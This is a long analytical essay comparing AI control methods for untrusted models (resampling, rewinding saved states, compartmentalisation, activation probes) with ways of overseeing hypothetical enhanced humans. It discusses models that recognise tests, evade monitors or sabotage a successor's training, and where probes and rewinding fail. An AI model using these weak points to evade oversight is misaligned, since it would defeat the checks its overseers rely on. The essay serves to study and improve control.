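# Where the analogy between untrusted AI models and untrusted enhanced humans breaks down

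## The comparison and what it takes for granted

AI control is a branch of AI safety research about how to get useful work from an AI model that may be working against the organisation using it. Researchers design safeguards that should hold even if the model is trying to defeat them. They developed this approach for software, but some writers on AI risk also want to raise human intelligence far above its present range. If such people existed and nobody could be sure of their values, would the same safeguards work on them? Many would not, because they rely on properties of software that brains don't have.

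### Untrusted models

The AI models in this comparison are mostly large language models, neural networks that developers train on enormous amounts of text. Increasingly they work as agents, running programs, sending messages and changing files as well as answering questions. A model's next action depends on its weights (the numbers set by training) and its context (the text currently in front of it), which together make up its state. A developer can know this state exactly and still not know what goals, if any, the training produced.

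Alignment research tries to give AI models the right goals. Control research starts from the possibility that alignment has failed and nobody has noticed. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research organisation Redwood Research, told computer security specialists in *AI Control and Why AI Security People Should Care* (2025) that safety measures have to withstand subversion by the AIs themselves, and that developers should think of those AIs as potential insider threats. In engineering, control usually means keeping a running system on course despite disturbances, as an autopilot does in gusts of wind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes this from the harder problem of controlling highly capable systems that may try to undermine the mechanisms that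 control them.

In this work, a model is "untrusted" if it is capable enough to do serious harm and nobody has shown it to be well-intentioned. A benign model therefore counts as untrusted until someone can demonstrate that it is benign. This is hard to demonstrate through testing because a hostile model would also behave well if it could tell the test from real use, and Casper and Mindermann report that models can now often tell. Control avoids this problem by focusing on what harm a model could get away with, whatever its intentions. Overseers limit what the model can reach, watch what it does, check its work, and test the whole arrangement against people who play the part of a hostile model.

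Banks and intelligence services have always faced this problem, because they have to give valuable access to people whose minds they can't fully read. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as any person who abuses an organisation's trust in a way that could do damage, and they point out that the definition works equally well for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". They also borrow a standard account of what makes people trustworthy: benign intentions, integrity, competence and consistency. They think the last three carry over to AI reasonably well, but that "benign intentions" is less clear-cut. With an enhanced person, it would be clear enough what having an intention means, and competence would hardly be in doubt, but we wouldn't know what the person's intentions were.

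AI workers and enhanced humans also differ in number. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), Shlegeris observed that AI workers combine the hard parts of two familiar security problems. They need broad access, as employees do, and they outnumber the people guarding against them, as a website's outside users do. A first small group of enhanced researchers would need the same broad access but would not outnumber the people guarding against them.

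### Who the enhanced people would be

Here, an enhanced person is a biological human whose cognitive ability has been raised well beyond the usual range by genetic, medical or implanted means. Gains from schooling or coffee don't count. Proposed thresholds differ, even between two papers by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification (HIA) and favours it. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen (2026) calls an increase of 30 or 50 IQ points "strong", enough to turn an average person into a genius or a genius into a world-class one. In his earlier survey, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) sets a higher target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean. About one person in a trillion would reach that level by chance, so probably none of the roughly eight billion people alive has.

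As of December 2026, nobody has gained anything like this from any technique. The possible routes to it are at very different stages of development.

Embryo selection is the furthest along. A fertility clinic creates several embryos, reads their DNA, adds up the small effects of many genetic variants into a single score, and transfers the embryo whose score the parents prefer. *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that companies already sell this service to parents who want to lower their children's risk of disease. But choosing once among a few embryos gains far less than seven standard deviations, and the number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the size of the gain. The ambitious versions therefore depend on making eggs and sperm from ordinary cells in the laboratory, so that technicians could produce huge numbers of candidates and select over many rounds. By late 2025, biologists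 had made eggs and sperm this way in mice but not in humans.

Hopes for large IQ gains rest on a simple calculation. In 2024 the available genetic scores explained a little over 12 percent of the variation in IQ. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that share, or slightly more than one third. If technicians could raise the score by ten standard deviations, IQ should therefore rise by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. Benson-Tilsen treats this as a lower bound. It exceeds his 2026 yardstick, but would bring a child who would otherwise have been average less than halfway to seven standard deviations. The estimate also makes the strong assumption that small genetic effects keep adding up linearly far outside the range in which anyone has measured them.

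Gene editing would write the wanted variants directly into a cell's genome. Benson-Tilsen thinks the main obstacle is setting the chemical marks that govern which of the cell's genes are active. Without the right marks, a cell with an excellent genome won't develop into a healthy baby, and nobody fully knows how to set them. Reliably making many edits at once is also a major challenge. Editing the brain cells of adults is another option, but his optimistic estimate of the most it could achieve is two or three standard deviations, since many of the relevant genes have already had their effect by adulthood and many cells would never receive the edit.

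The same survey dismisses existing "smart drugs" in one word. It rates signalling molecules that might give an adult brain back a child's capacity for learning as slightly more promising, though its author admits he hasn't examined the idea closely enough to know whether it makes sense. The path for implants is clearer, but much work remains. The devices of 2024 offered fewer than 10,000 connections to the brain, while a major effect on problem-solving would probably take more than a million, and their electrodes killed more neurons than they recorded from.

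Nobody knows how long this might take, but some people have given reasons for their estimates. In November 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge estimated that the reproductive technologies could be ready for wide use in 15 to 30 years. The children would then need at least 20 years to grow up and begin contributing to science, and more time to solve any particular problem. He puts the total at roughly 40 to 50 years at the least, which would be in the last decades of the century. In the discussion beneath *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one participant thought that $200 million to $1 billion might plausibly produce the technique within five or ten years, after which the children would still have to grow up. Another offered 50 years as a wild guess. Implants and adult treatments, if they worked, would not require waiting for a generation to grow up.

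### Why anyone makes the comparison

Much of the interest in enhanced people comes from writers who are worried about AI. Benson-Tilsen (2025), *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues roughly that nobody knows how to build a very powerful AI that is safe, because the necessary ideas are missing and difficult ideas come from brainpower. On this view, trial and error can't replace those ideas, because the first serious mistake with such a system might kill everyone, so humanity needs cleverer people before it builds one. He cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, who sees enhancement as a main way to avoid disaster, provided that something first delays the technology. The enhanced researchers would then solve alignment.

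Under this plan, the enhanced researchers would decide which AI systems were safe to build, using arguments that their unenhanced colleagues might not be able to follow. If their values had drifted from everyone else's, or had never matched them, the mismatch would do the most damage in this role and be hardest for others to catch. An organisation that hands its safety research to a very capable AI model faces much the same worry.

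Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists reasons to worry about enhancing human intelligence. The ways society has learned to instill values in ordinary people and notice when they lie might not work on minds far outside the usual range. The first families or governments to use the technology might be the reckless ones. And a method that raises only what IQ tests measure could produce people who are more capable but no wiser, which he compares to a three-year-old with an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. He compiled the list as an exercise in doubting his own position and does not believe all of it, so it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely that is. Others are more optimistic. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, for example, argues that people with implants could keep their values steady by introspection.

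Millidge argues that aligning enhanced people is a deeper and less tractable problem than aligning AI. He points out that humans already have strong drives for power and status, that some can keep up a deception for years, and that power tends to make them worse. Researchers still debate how much AI systems scheme, whereas human scheming is a matter of historical record. Developers can also inspect, rewind and retrain a model in ways that are impossible with a person. They need to get only one set of weights right before copying it, while each enhanced person would be a separate case with a separate upbringing. Millidge roughly estimates that, at $100,000 per child, a trillion dollars would pay for about ten million enhanced children a year. He concludes that if we can't align systems that we designed ourselves and can experiment on at will, we have no hope with people. The only advantage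 he grants to enhancing humans is that it leaves more time to prepare.

The point about access is strong, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself. How much control overseers need depends on how far wrong a mind starts out, and someone who grows up with ordinary human attachments may need less correction than a network whose goals are unknown. Millidge recognizes this and argues separately that human values are not unique to people. He thinks they are largely cultural and passed on through language, and that language models learn them from text. A reader who rejects that argument could accept everything he writes about access and still feel safer with the enhanced person. "No hope" also seems too strong, since societies already get by, imperfectly, with billions of people whose minds nobody can read or reset.

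Two years before Millidge, Quintin Pope had ranked humans and AIs the same way. Pope's essay "AI is centralizing by default; let's not make it worse" appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 21 September 2023 as part of its *AI Pause Debate (2023)*. Pope argued that AIs would probably be much easier to control than people because developers have more ways to influence them, they have far fewer rights with which to resist, and research on controlling them is easier to do. Unlike Millidge, Pope worried that if governments and rich companies could convert money directly into loyal intelligence, power would become concentrated among very few people. Pope conceded that humanity has had millennia of practice at controlling humans, but thought it plausible that our ability to control AI was already roughly equal.

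Pope's essay uses "control" more broadly than AI control research does. Pope includes training, which shapes what a model is disposed to do, while AI control starts from the suspicion that this shaping didn't work as intended. One reader also objected that whatever makes a model easy for its developers to edit would make it easy for the model to edit itself, if it gained access. Pope's claim that models were becoming more controllable as they grew has also held up poorly. By 2026 Casper and Mindermann were describing behaviour that undermines control as a major challenge for safety testing in practice. The comparison with people could still hold, because a model may be harder to control than Pope expected but easier to control than a person.

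### Five assumptions

Apart from training, overseers have five advantages over a model. Control researchers seldom need to spell them out because they mostly hold for software.

| Assumption | With a model | With a biological person |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers can reset the state | They reload the saved weights and context | Nobody can return a brain to an earlier state |
| Overseers can read the internals | They can record every number the network computes, though interpreting the numbers is hard | Scans give a coarse signal, and the subject knows about the scanner |
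| Overseers can limit knowledge of the monitors | They choose much of what the model sees | People talk, read and remember |
| Testers can supply the policy | They decide how the model behaves during a test | They would have to imagine someone much cleverer than themselves |
| Nobody needs consent | The model has no legal right to refuse | The person has one |

"Policy" in the fourth row means the rule, explicit or not, that an agent uses to choose its actions in each situation. To test whether a safeguard holds, testers can choose a hostile policy themselves and see how much damage it does, without waiting for a model to turn hostile.

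Overseers have only partial control over models, so the middle column is less certain than it looks. Casper and Mindermann find it unclear how much practical value studying a model's internals adds over simpler methods, and a model that can recognise a test has evidently learned something about the people watching it. The row on consent differs from the others because it rests on law and custom, not on how the mind is built. A legislature could give models a right to refuse, and governments have taken that right away from people.

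The comparison covers only biological people. As Benson-Tilsen points out, operators could copy a software emulation of a person's brain, read all of its internals and rerun its computations exactly. An emulated person would therefore belong with the models in at least the first two rows.

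## Copying, rewinding and erasing memory

Anyone with access to an AI model's weights and context can save its state in a file, copy it to other machines, and restart the model from the same point a minute or a year later. Much of what overseers can learn about an untrusted model depends on this ability. Some drugs and medical treatments affect human memory, but even their most promising results fall far short of returning a person to an earlier state.

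### What a saved state allows

Suppose a company has a model review changes to its software, and the model approves a change with a serious security hole in it. The overseers want to know whether this was a fluke, so they reload the saved state and ask for the review again. A language model computes a probability for every word that could come next, and a program then picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the second review can differ from the first. Researchers call this resampling. The answers are independent of one another, because every run starts from the same file and leaves no trace in the next. (If the program always picks the most probable word, the runs come out the same or nearly so, and there is little point in repeating them.)

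Let p be the probability that the model does a particular bad thing in this situation. Because the runs are independent, the chance that it never does it in n runs is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2 percent, one run has a 2 percent chance of revealing the problem, and 150 runs have about a 95 percent chance.

The overseers usually don't know p, but they can estimate an upper bound on it from runs in which nothing went wrong. After n clean runs in a row, the 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which such a streak would have a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

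| Runs (n) | Upper bound on p if no run goes wrong | Chance of at least one bad run if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2% |
| 20 | 14% | 33% |
| 150 | 2% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |

Whether 0.3 percent is low enough depends on how often the situation comes up. A model that encounters it a thousand times a day could misbehave three times a day on average, and a thousand clean test runs would not rule that out. Overseers would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing an act with a probability of one in 10,000. They would also need to recognise it. If 2 percent of runs produce bad reviews and the people checking them miss half of the bad ones, 150 runs have about a 78 percent chance of exposing the problem, instead of 95 percent.

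A saved state also lets researchers change one thing at a time. They can make two copies, add a single sentence to the context of one (for example, that nobody will check this review), and run each copy a thousand times. If the model approves bad code in 6 percent of runs with the sentence and 1 percent without it, the sentence almost certainly caused the difference, because the copies were otherwise identical and chance would hardly ever produce a gap that large over so many runs.

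After a test, the overseers can rewind the model to its earlier state, so that nothing it saw or worked out during the test affects what it does next. If the model works out halfway through that the situation is staged, it has to work that out again after the rewind.

Resampling is good at finding rare behaviour in a situation that somebody has thought to test, but the probability p applies only to that situation, however much computing power is available. Suppose a model reviews ordinary code honestly but would sabotage the training of its own successor if it got the opportunity. It could pass a million reviews of ordinary code, and the upper bound on p would be tiny and correct, but overseers would learn nothing about the sabotage. To learn about it, they would have to give the model that opportunity or a convincing imitation of it, and models can now often tell an imitation from the real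 thing.

### Why nobody can run the same person twice

Suppose an enhanced researcher does the reviewing instead, and she reviews twenty changes honestly. If her decisions were independent, the table would give an upper bound of 14 percent, which would already be weak assurance about somebody with access to dangerous systems. But they aren't independent, because she remembers her earlier decisions when she makes later ones. She may have decided on her first morning to behave impeccably for a year, in which case the overseers have observed only one decision, and the upper bound is 95 percent.

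Most people would fall somewhere between these extremes. Survey statisticians make a rough correction for similar answers by dividing the number of answers, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between any two of them. If r were 0.3, the twenty decisions would be worth about three independent ones, and the bound would be about 63 percent. The correction was derived for averages, so it is only a guide here, and nobody would know r. Showing her the same change twenty times would not help either, because she would soon notice the repetition and wonder about the reason for it.

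The deeper difficulty has had a name since the statistician Paul Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called it the fundamental problem of causal inference. Take some unit u, which could be a person, a machine or a plot of land, and two things that might be done to it, a treatment t and an alternative c. Write Y_t(u) for the result that would follow t, and Y_c(u) for the result that would follow c. The effect of t on u, compared with c, is the difference

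Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

Only one of the two things can happen to u at a given time, so nobody can observe both results or the difference between them. Holland's example is a ten-year-old who spends a year on a new arithmetic course. The child gets a test score at the end of the year, but there will never be a score for the same child after the same year on the old course. An overseer has the same problem in finding out whether this researcher would have behaved differently if she had thought nobody was watching.

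People routinely get round the problem by making assumptions. To find out whether a switch controls a light, you flick it and look. Holland explains that this works if the response doesn't depend on when you try it (temporal stability) and if trying it once doesn't change what happens the next time (causal transience). Another way is to assume that two units are interchangeable (unit homogeneity), apply t to one and c to the other, and compare the results. Holland says scientists can make these assumptions plausible through careful work but can't prove them.

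With a model, the overseers come much closer to proof. They can compare two copies digit by digit and confirm that the files are the same, so they don't need to argue that the copies are similar enough. Reloading the file removes any changes an earlier run made. Runs still vary randomly, so the overseers compare rates over many runs instead of single answers.

All these assumptions fail for a person, and the most troublesome failure is that measuring people changes them. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025), a review of ways to produce test questions by machine, summarizes several meta-analyses of how people's scores change when they retake an ability test. If the questions are the same, scores rise by 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations, or about six points on an IQ scale. If the questions are new, they rise by 0.22 to 0.23 standard deviations,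 or a little over three points. The gain is larger when the second test follows soon after the first, but it is still noticeable after several years. New questions that differ from the old ones only on the surface, such as in their names and numbers, often produce almost as large a gain as repeating the same questions.

People who retake cognitive ability tests keep improving for a while. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) pooled 174 samples from 122 studies. According to *The Impact of Situational Test Anxiety on Retest Effects*, it found that scores rose up to the third sitting and then levelled off. The 203 participants in *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* improved by about ten IQ points with each of three assessments, much more than the pooled figures would suggest.

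People of high general ability gain more than others from retaking a test. Sommer and Arendasy discuss one explanation at most length, which is that people use spare attention during a test to work out better ways of solving the problems, and those who find the test easy have more attention to spare. If so, enhanced people might gain the most, though nobody has data on people that able. The explanation also suggests that the gains could be reduced by picking questions that each person has only an even chance of getting right. People do gain less from retaking tests that adapt their difficulty in this way.

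These results are about puzzles, and the gains seem to be confined to the particular skills the tests require. A test of honesty might make people either more careful or more relaxed, but in both cases the first test would have changed the person taking the second. Doctors who compare two drugs in the same patient leave a gap between them so that the first can wear off, but the knowledge of having been tested doesn't wear off on a predictable schedule.

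Holland describes one more way round the fundamental problem, and most research on people relies on it. Researchers assign many people at random to t or c, take the average result in each group, and subtract:

T = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c).

Here E stands for the average over the population. Random assignment matters because it makes the two groups alike, on average, in everything except the treatment. But T describes the population, while overseers of an untrusted person are interested in one individual. Holland warns that if the effect varies a lot from one person to the next, the average may be irrelevant to a particular individual, however carefully it is estimated.

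So an organisation that wants a second draw has to use other people or other days. It can give one task to several researchers who don't confer. Suppose twenty of them meet the same temptation once each and none gives in. Their decisions are roughly independent, and if the twenty are a fair sample, the 14 percent bound is valid again, but p is now an average over people of this kind. An average of 5 percent could mean that everyone gives in one time in twenty, or that one person in twenty always does and the rest never do. The average amount of damage is the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to somebody deciding whether to trust a particular colleague. Giving several people the same problem is more useful for checking the work itself, because a flaw that one of them planted is unlikely to appear in the others' answers unless they have agreed on it.

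A clinic that could produce one enhanced embryo might be able to produce several with the same genome. These identical twins seem a closer substitute for copies of a model, but the genome is only a small part of a person's state. By the time twins are old enough to work, they have had different illnesses, friends and quarrels, and their brains would have developed somewhat differently even without these. One twin's honesty is therefore only weak evidence about the other's, and each set of twins is a very small sample.

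Following one person through many tasks over several years at least produces evidence about the right person, and most trust between people is based on such records. But during those years the person also grows older, learns the job and gains access to more important systems, and the record can't isolate the effect of any one of these changes. It also can't distinguish an honest person from a dishonest one who is waiting for a chance to misbehave.

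An organisation that distrusts an enhanced researcher's work can still undo it by throwing the result away, restoring yesterday's version of the software from a backup, and asking somebody else to start again. Companies already do this with human work, and for many purposes it's enough. But they can't restore yesterday's version of the researcher. She will start her next piece of work knowing that they rejected the last one, and probably which part they objected to. If overseers rewind a model to a point before it did the work, it will have no memory of the rejection. Some acts can't be undone in either case, since reloading a model doesn't retrieve a secret it has already emailed to a stranger.

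### Blocking new memories

The closest equivalent to rewinding a person would be removing a memory. Some drugs prevent memories from forming. Other treatments are meant to weaken existing memories, but their effectiveness is much less certain.

Midazolam, a sedative, belongs to the first group. Doctors give it before operations and unpleasant examinations, partly so that patients won't remember them. It strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens neurons. *Neuropsychopharmacological effects of midazolam on the human brain* (Wang, Sun and Liang, 2020) reports that it interferes with the encoding of new information but doesn't harm what the patient learned before the dose, and that it acts for one to two hours. In *Recovery of memory retention after anesthesia with remimazolam*, patients given that related drug also kept their memories from before the anaesthetic and lost those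 from just after it.

Even within its window, midazolam works unevenly. *Amnesia of the Operating Room in the B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL Clinical Trials* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2016) covered 5,339 surgical patients from hospitals that typically gave the drug in a holding area before taking patients to the operating room. In telephone interviews thirty days after surgery, 59.5 percent had no memory of the operating room before they went under, but plenty of others remembered it. The share who had forgotten was 50.7 percent in the youngest group and 70 percent in the oldest. Patients who had received the highest doses were 1.31 times as likely to have forgotten the room as patients who had received none. Even if the drug caused that whole difference, it would account for only about a quarter of the forgetting in the high-dose group (0.31 divided by 1.31), and the rest must have had other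 causes.

For an overseer, midazolam has two bigger problems than unreliability. It has to be in the blood before the event, so it can't remove the memory of something that has already gone wrong. It also leaves a person unfit to do the work. Wang and colleagues describe weaker connections, even under light sedation, within the brain networks that support planning, problem-solving and language. If an organisation tested a sedated researcher's character, it would learn only how she behaves under sedation.

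The researcher might also retain some memory of the test. Light sedation impairs explicit memory, which people can consciously report, but largely spares implicit memory, which shows up only in how they respond. She could be unable to describe the test and still feel uneasy when she next entered the room where it took place.

### Weakening old memories

For most of the twentieth century, neuroscientists thought that a memory was fragile for some minutes or hours and then became fixed. National Geographic's *Shocking Memories Away* (2013) describes experiments that challenged this view. In 1968 Donald Lewis and colleagues trained rats to fear a sound, played it again a day later, and immediately gave the rats an electroconvulsive shock, after which the rats lost their fear. Recalling the memory seemed to have made it fragile again. Another group failed to repeat the result the following year,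 and most of the field lost interest until 2000, when Karim Nader showed in rats that a drug could erase an old fear if it reached the brain during recall. The drug blocked the production of proteins, which suggested that the brain has to rebuild a memory after recalling it. Neuroscientists call this rebuilding reconsolidation, and in principle anything that disrupts it could weaken a memory of any age.

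Researchers could not inject such a drug into human brains, so they turned to propranolol, a common heart medicine that blocks some of the effects of adrenaline and related chemicals. In *Beyond extinction*, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009) taught volunteers to associate one picture of a spider with an electric shock and another with safety. They measured fear by playing a loud noise and recording how hard the volunteers blinked, because frightened people startle more. On the second day, twenty volunteers took propranolol and saw the feared picture again, twenty took a placebo and saw it, and twenty took propranolol without seeing it.

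On the third day, the people who had taken propranolol with the reminder did not startle more at the feared picture than at the safe one. The other two groups were still afraid. Kindt and colleagues then gave more shocks, a standard way of reviving a fear that has faded, and the fear returned in the placebo group but not in the group that had taken propranolol with the reminder. They cautioned that no behavioural procedure could show whether the fear memory was gone or the volunteers had merely lost access to it.

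The treatment had removed the volunteers' fear, but when asked, they still knew which picture came with a shock. For someone who wanted to undo a failed test of an untrusted person, this is close to the worst possible combination, because the person would remember exactly what had happened and would no longer be nervous about it.

The effect on fear has itself proved hard to repeat. *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation* (Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory and co-authored by Kindt, was an attempt to reproduce a later finding that propranolol works only if the reminder contains exactly one surprise. The researchers registered their plan in advance, gave propranolol to 91 students after reminders with no surprise, one surprise or several, and found no sign of the expected effect in the one-surprise group. This is weaker evidence against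 the effect than it sounds, because the other two groups had not kept a measurable fear either, so the study could not show whether propranolol spared fear in those groups. *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, an earlier paper from the laboratory, reported another failure, again with volunteers who had learned the fear only weakly.

Pooling the studies has not settled the matter. In *Impairing memory reconsolidation with propranolol in healthy and clinical samples*, Pigeon, Lonergan and colleagues combined the placebo-controlled trials and measured the effect as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups in standard deviations. They got −0.51 from 14 studies of healthy adults and −0.42 from 12 studies of patients with trauma, addictions or phobias. Both are moderate effects in the hoped-for direction, and they called the phenomenon robust and well replicated.

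A few months later Steenen, van Westrhenen and colleagues (2022), in *Updated and rectified meta-analysis shows no effect of propranolol versus placebo*, replied that the patient trials were too varied to pool. They kept only the four that dealt with psychological trauma or related fears and had a low risk of bias. These gave a pooled estimate of −0.39, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.87 to 0.08, which includes zero, so the effect was no longer statistically significant. But the estimate had barely moved, and four small trials can't support a conclusion as strong as "no effect".

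Steenen and colleagues ran a second analysis that included newer and unpublished trials, and its interval ran from −2.07 to 1.04. This analysis is hard to interpret because one of those trials is listed there with a huge effect and a standard error of 0.04, which is implausibly small for 44 patients. Overall, propranolol may take some of the emotion out of some memories, but how much varies a lot between studies.

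Electroconvulsive therapy (ECT) comes closer to erasing the content of a memory. Doctors use it for severe depression that hasn't responded to other treatments, passing a brief current through the brain of an anaesthetised patient to cause a seizure. Marijn Kroes and colleagues in the Netherlands showed patients already having ECT two illustrated stories, one about a kidnapping and one about a car accident. A week later they reminded each patient of one story by showing part of its first slide and asking about it, and then some of the patients had their ECT. The memory test came a day later, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

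National Geographic gives the scores for the 39 patients tested. After ECT, patients correctly answered 25 percent of the four-option questions about the story they had been reminded of, the rate expected from guessing, and 35 percent of those about the other story. Patients who had the reminder without ECT got about half right for the reminded story and 40 percent for the other. ECT seems to have selectively disrupted the memory that was in use, as it had in Lewis's rats.

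The result is impressive, but the memory was faint. Even the patients who had no ECT after the reminder scored only 15 points above guessing on the other story, which they had last seen a week before. Memories that matter to people are stronger and older. Scheepens, van Waarde and colleagues (2020), including Kroes, tried the method on some of those in *Effectiveness of Emotional Memory Reactivation vs Control Memory Reactivation Before Electroconvulsive Therapy*.

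In a trial by Scheepens and colleagues, an assistant read some patients a short account before each session of ECT, describing a painful episode from their own lives that they connected with their depression. The other patients heard a talk about sleep, exercise and drug use. Among the 66 patients in the final analysis, 25 percent of the first group and 29 percent of the second recovered from their depression, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial measured depression, not recall, so it is only indirect evidence about memory. The researchers thought that the old memories might have been too resistant to change, or that the ten minutes between the reminder and the ECT might have been too long.

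Other results are mixed. In *Traumatic memory retrieval followed by electroconvulsive therapy* (2023), a pilot study of 14 people with post-traumatic stress disorder, patients improved more if they recalled the trauma before treatment than if they recalled something neutral. *Electroconvulsive Shock Does Not Impair the Reconsolidation* (Elahi, Hong and Ploski, 2020) found no effect on learned fear in animals. *Is Reconsolidation a General Property of Memory?* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2021) reports that researchers still disagree about whether memories of facts and events reconsolidate at all, and whether old memories do.

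Even if the most favourable of these results were reliable, the treatment would make a poor rewind. It starts by reminding the person of the episode the overseers want her to forget. At best, it then affects only her memory of that episode, not the conclusions she has since drawn from it. If she decided after the test that her employers were not to be trusted, she could forget the test and still distrust them. Her diary would still mention the test, her colleagues might too, and she would know that she had been to hospital. The treatment also raises the question of whether she agreed to it. Rewinding a model leaves no such traces, because reloading the file undoes everything at once, including changes nobody thought to look for.

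### Keeping knowledge apart

Since organisations can't make people forget what they know, they try to limit what each person learns. Intelligence services and military laboratories call this compartmentalisation. They divide a project into parts and give each person only the information their part requires. Thousands of people at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, helped to enrich uranium for the first atomic bomb without knowing what they were making.

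Scientists do the same on a small scale, as in two of the memory experiments. In the study by Stemerding and colleagues, the researcher who ran the sessions did not know how the results were coming out, so her expectations couldn't influence the students. In the trial by Scheepens and colleagues, neither the doctors who gave the treatment nor the people who scored its effects knew which patients had heard which kind of reminder. Nobody suspected these researchers of anything, but keeping the information from them was easier than asking them to ignore it.

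Compartmentalisation gives an organisation some of the protection against an untrusted person that rewinding gives it against a model. If the researcher who designs a safeguard never learns where the organisation will use it, she can't easily plan around its location. If she leaves or turns out to be hostile, the organisation knows roughly what she could have taken with her. Overseers can limit what a model learns in the same way by choosing what goes into its context, and they can choose again for every task. A person keeps what she learned on earlier tasks, so somebody who has worked on six projects over ten years still knows something about all six when she moves to a seventh.

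The method also suits some kinds of work much better than others. An operator can watch a dial without knowing what it measures, but researchers need to see how the parts of a problem fit together. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that the technicians who did calculations for the bomb at Los Alamos worked many times faster once he had permission to tell them what the numbers were for. The enhanced people in these plans are supposed to solve problems that no one else has been able to solve, and an organisation that showed each of them only a fragment would lose much of the benefit of having them. They would also be better than most people at guessing the missing parts. An organisation may have to choose which secrets are worth hindering the research to protect, and share the others on the assumption that the enhanced people will know them permanently.

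### AI agents that remember

The contrast with humans was sharper for early chatbots than it is now. They began each conversation with only their weights and about a page of instructions, and nothing from the conversation remained in the model when it ended. As of 2026, many AI agents have persistent memory, which consists of notes they write in one session and read in a later one. An agent that works on a project for weeks may keep notes on what it has tried, what its users prefer, and what mistakes it has made. These notes affect what it does next, so they are part of its state, along with the weights and the context.

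Overseers can still rewind the agent completely if they save its notes together with everything else. But the notes may not all be in one place. An agent can leave a comment in shared software, message a colleague, or pass a finding to another agent that has its own memory. Ordinary office work leaves such traces even when the agent isn't trying to get round the overseers. If they then restore the agent but not its surroundings, it may open a shared document and read about a test it no longer remembers.

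Resampling gets harder for the same reason. When a model answers a question from a fixed text, the overseers can easily repeat the run a thousand times. When an agent spends two days changing files and exchanging messages with people, a faithful repeat needs copies of the files, and the people would have to say the same things again. Developers can build simulated environments that reset along with the agent, but the less closely these resemble real use, the less the overseers can learn about real use from the samples. The overseers may also be able to complete only a few dozen two-day runs, which would put them back near the top of the table, with an upper bound of several percent.

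Companies may also be reluctant to rewind an agent's memory. An agent with three weeks of useful notes is worth more than a fresh copy that has to learn the project again, much as an experienced employee is worth more than a new one. A company that wiped the memory after every suspicion would lose a lot of work, and its staff would soon look for reasons to avoid wiping it.

Much of the difference from a person remains, because overseers can open an agent's notes, search them, and delete a single entry. They can also run one copy of the agent with the entry and one without, and compare what the two do, which nobody can do with a human memory. But deleting an entry, like erasing an episode from a person's memory, can leave its effects behind, because the agent may already have written conclusions drawn from it into other notes. If developers keep training a model on its own experience, what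 it learns spreads through the weights, where nobody can pick it out line by line. The sure way to remove it then is to restore older copies of both the weights and the notes, which also loses everything useful the model has learned since.

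## Reading thoughts from activations and from brains

Overseers who can't return a person to an earlier state might still hope to find out what she is thinking. With a model they have a good starting point, because the computer running it has to calculate everything that happens inside it. A language model turns its context into probabilities for the next word through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and reading a model's thoughts requires working with them. In a person, the equivalent signals are electrical and chemical, and instruments pick up only a small part of them.

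### Recording and probing a model

If a model has 60 layers and each passes 5,000 numbers to the next, that makes 300,000 activations for every word or piece of a word it processes. A program can copy them all without altering any, so the model gives the same answer whether or not anyone is recording. Its context contains no sign of the recording, though it may have learned in training that developers record activations. Overseers who save the weights and the text don't have to decide in advance which activations to keep. They can repeat the calculation years later, get the same activations apart from tiny rounding differences, and study them with tools that didn't exist at the time.

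The simplest of these tools is a linear probe, a classifier that looks for one property, such as deception. It takes the activations at some layer, a₁ to aₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold t:

w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ > t.

If a layer had only three activations, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.4, and the probe's weights were 2, −1 and 0.5, the weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. With a threshold of 1, the probe would raise an alarm. A real probe adds up thousands of terms, but this takes far less computation than running the model, so overseers can check every word.

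The weights w are part of the probe and are separate from the model's own weights. To find them, researchers collect activations from when the model was deceptive and when it was honest, label them, and use a standard statistical procedure to find the weights that best separate the two sets. They then choose the threshold. A lower threshold catches more deception but raises more false alarms.

To label an example as deceptive, researchers have to know that the model was being deceptive. They know this if they told it to lie about the capital of France. But overseers are worried about undetected deception that nobody asked for, and they have few or no confirmed examples of it. A probe trained on instructed lies may detect something that accompanies them, such as playing a role or discussing dishonesty, rather than deception itself. It would still score well on other instructed lies, so the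 researchers might not notice the problem.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working with the AI company Anthropic, looked for a way to avoid the need for labels. They used a network's individual neurons, the small units that each compute one activation, as ready-made detectors. They chose neurons by what made them fire and what they contributed to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

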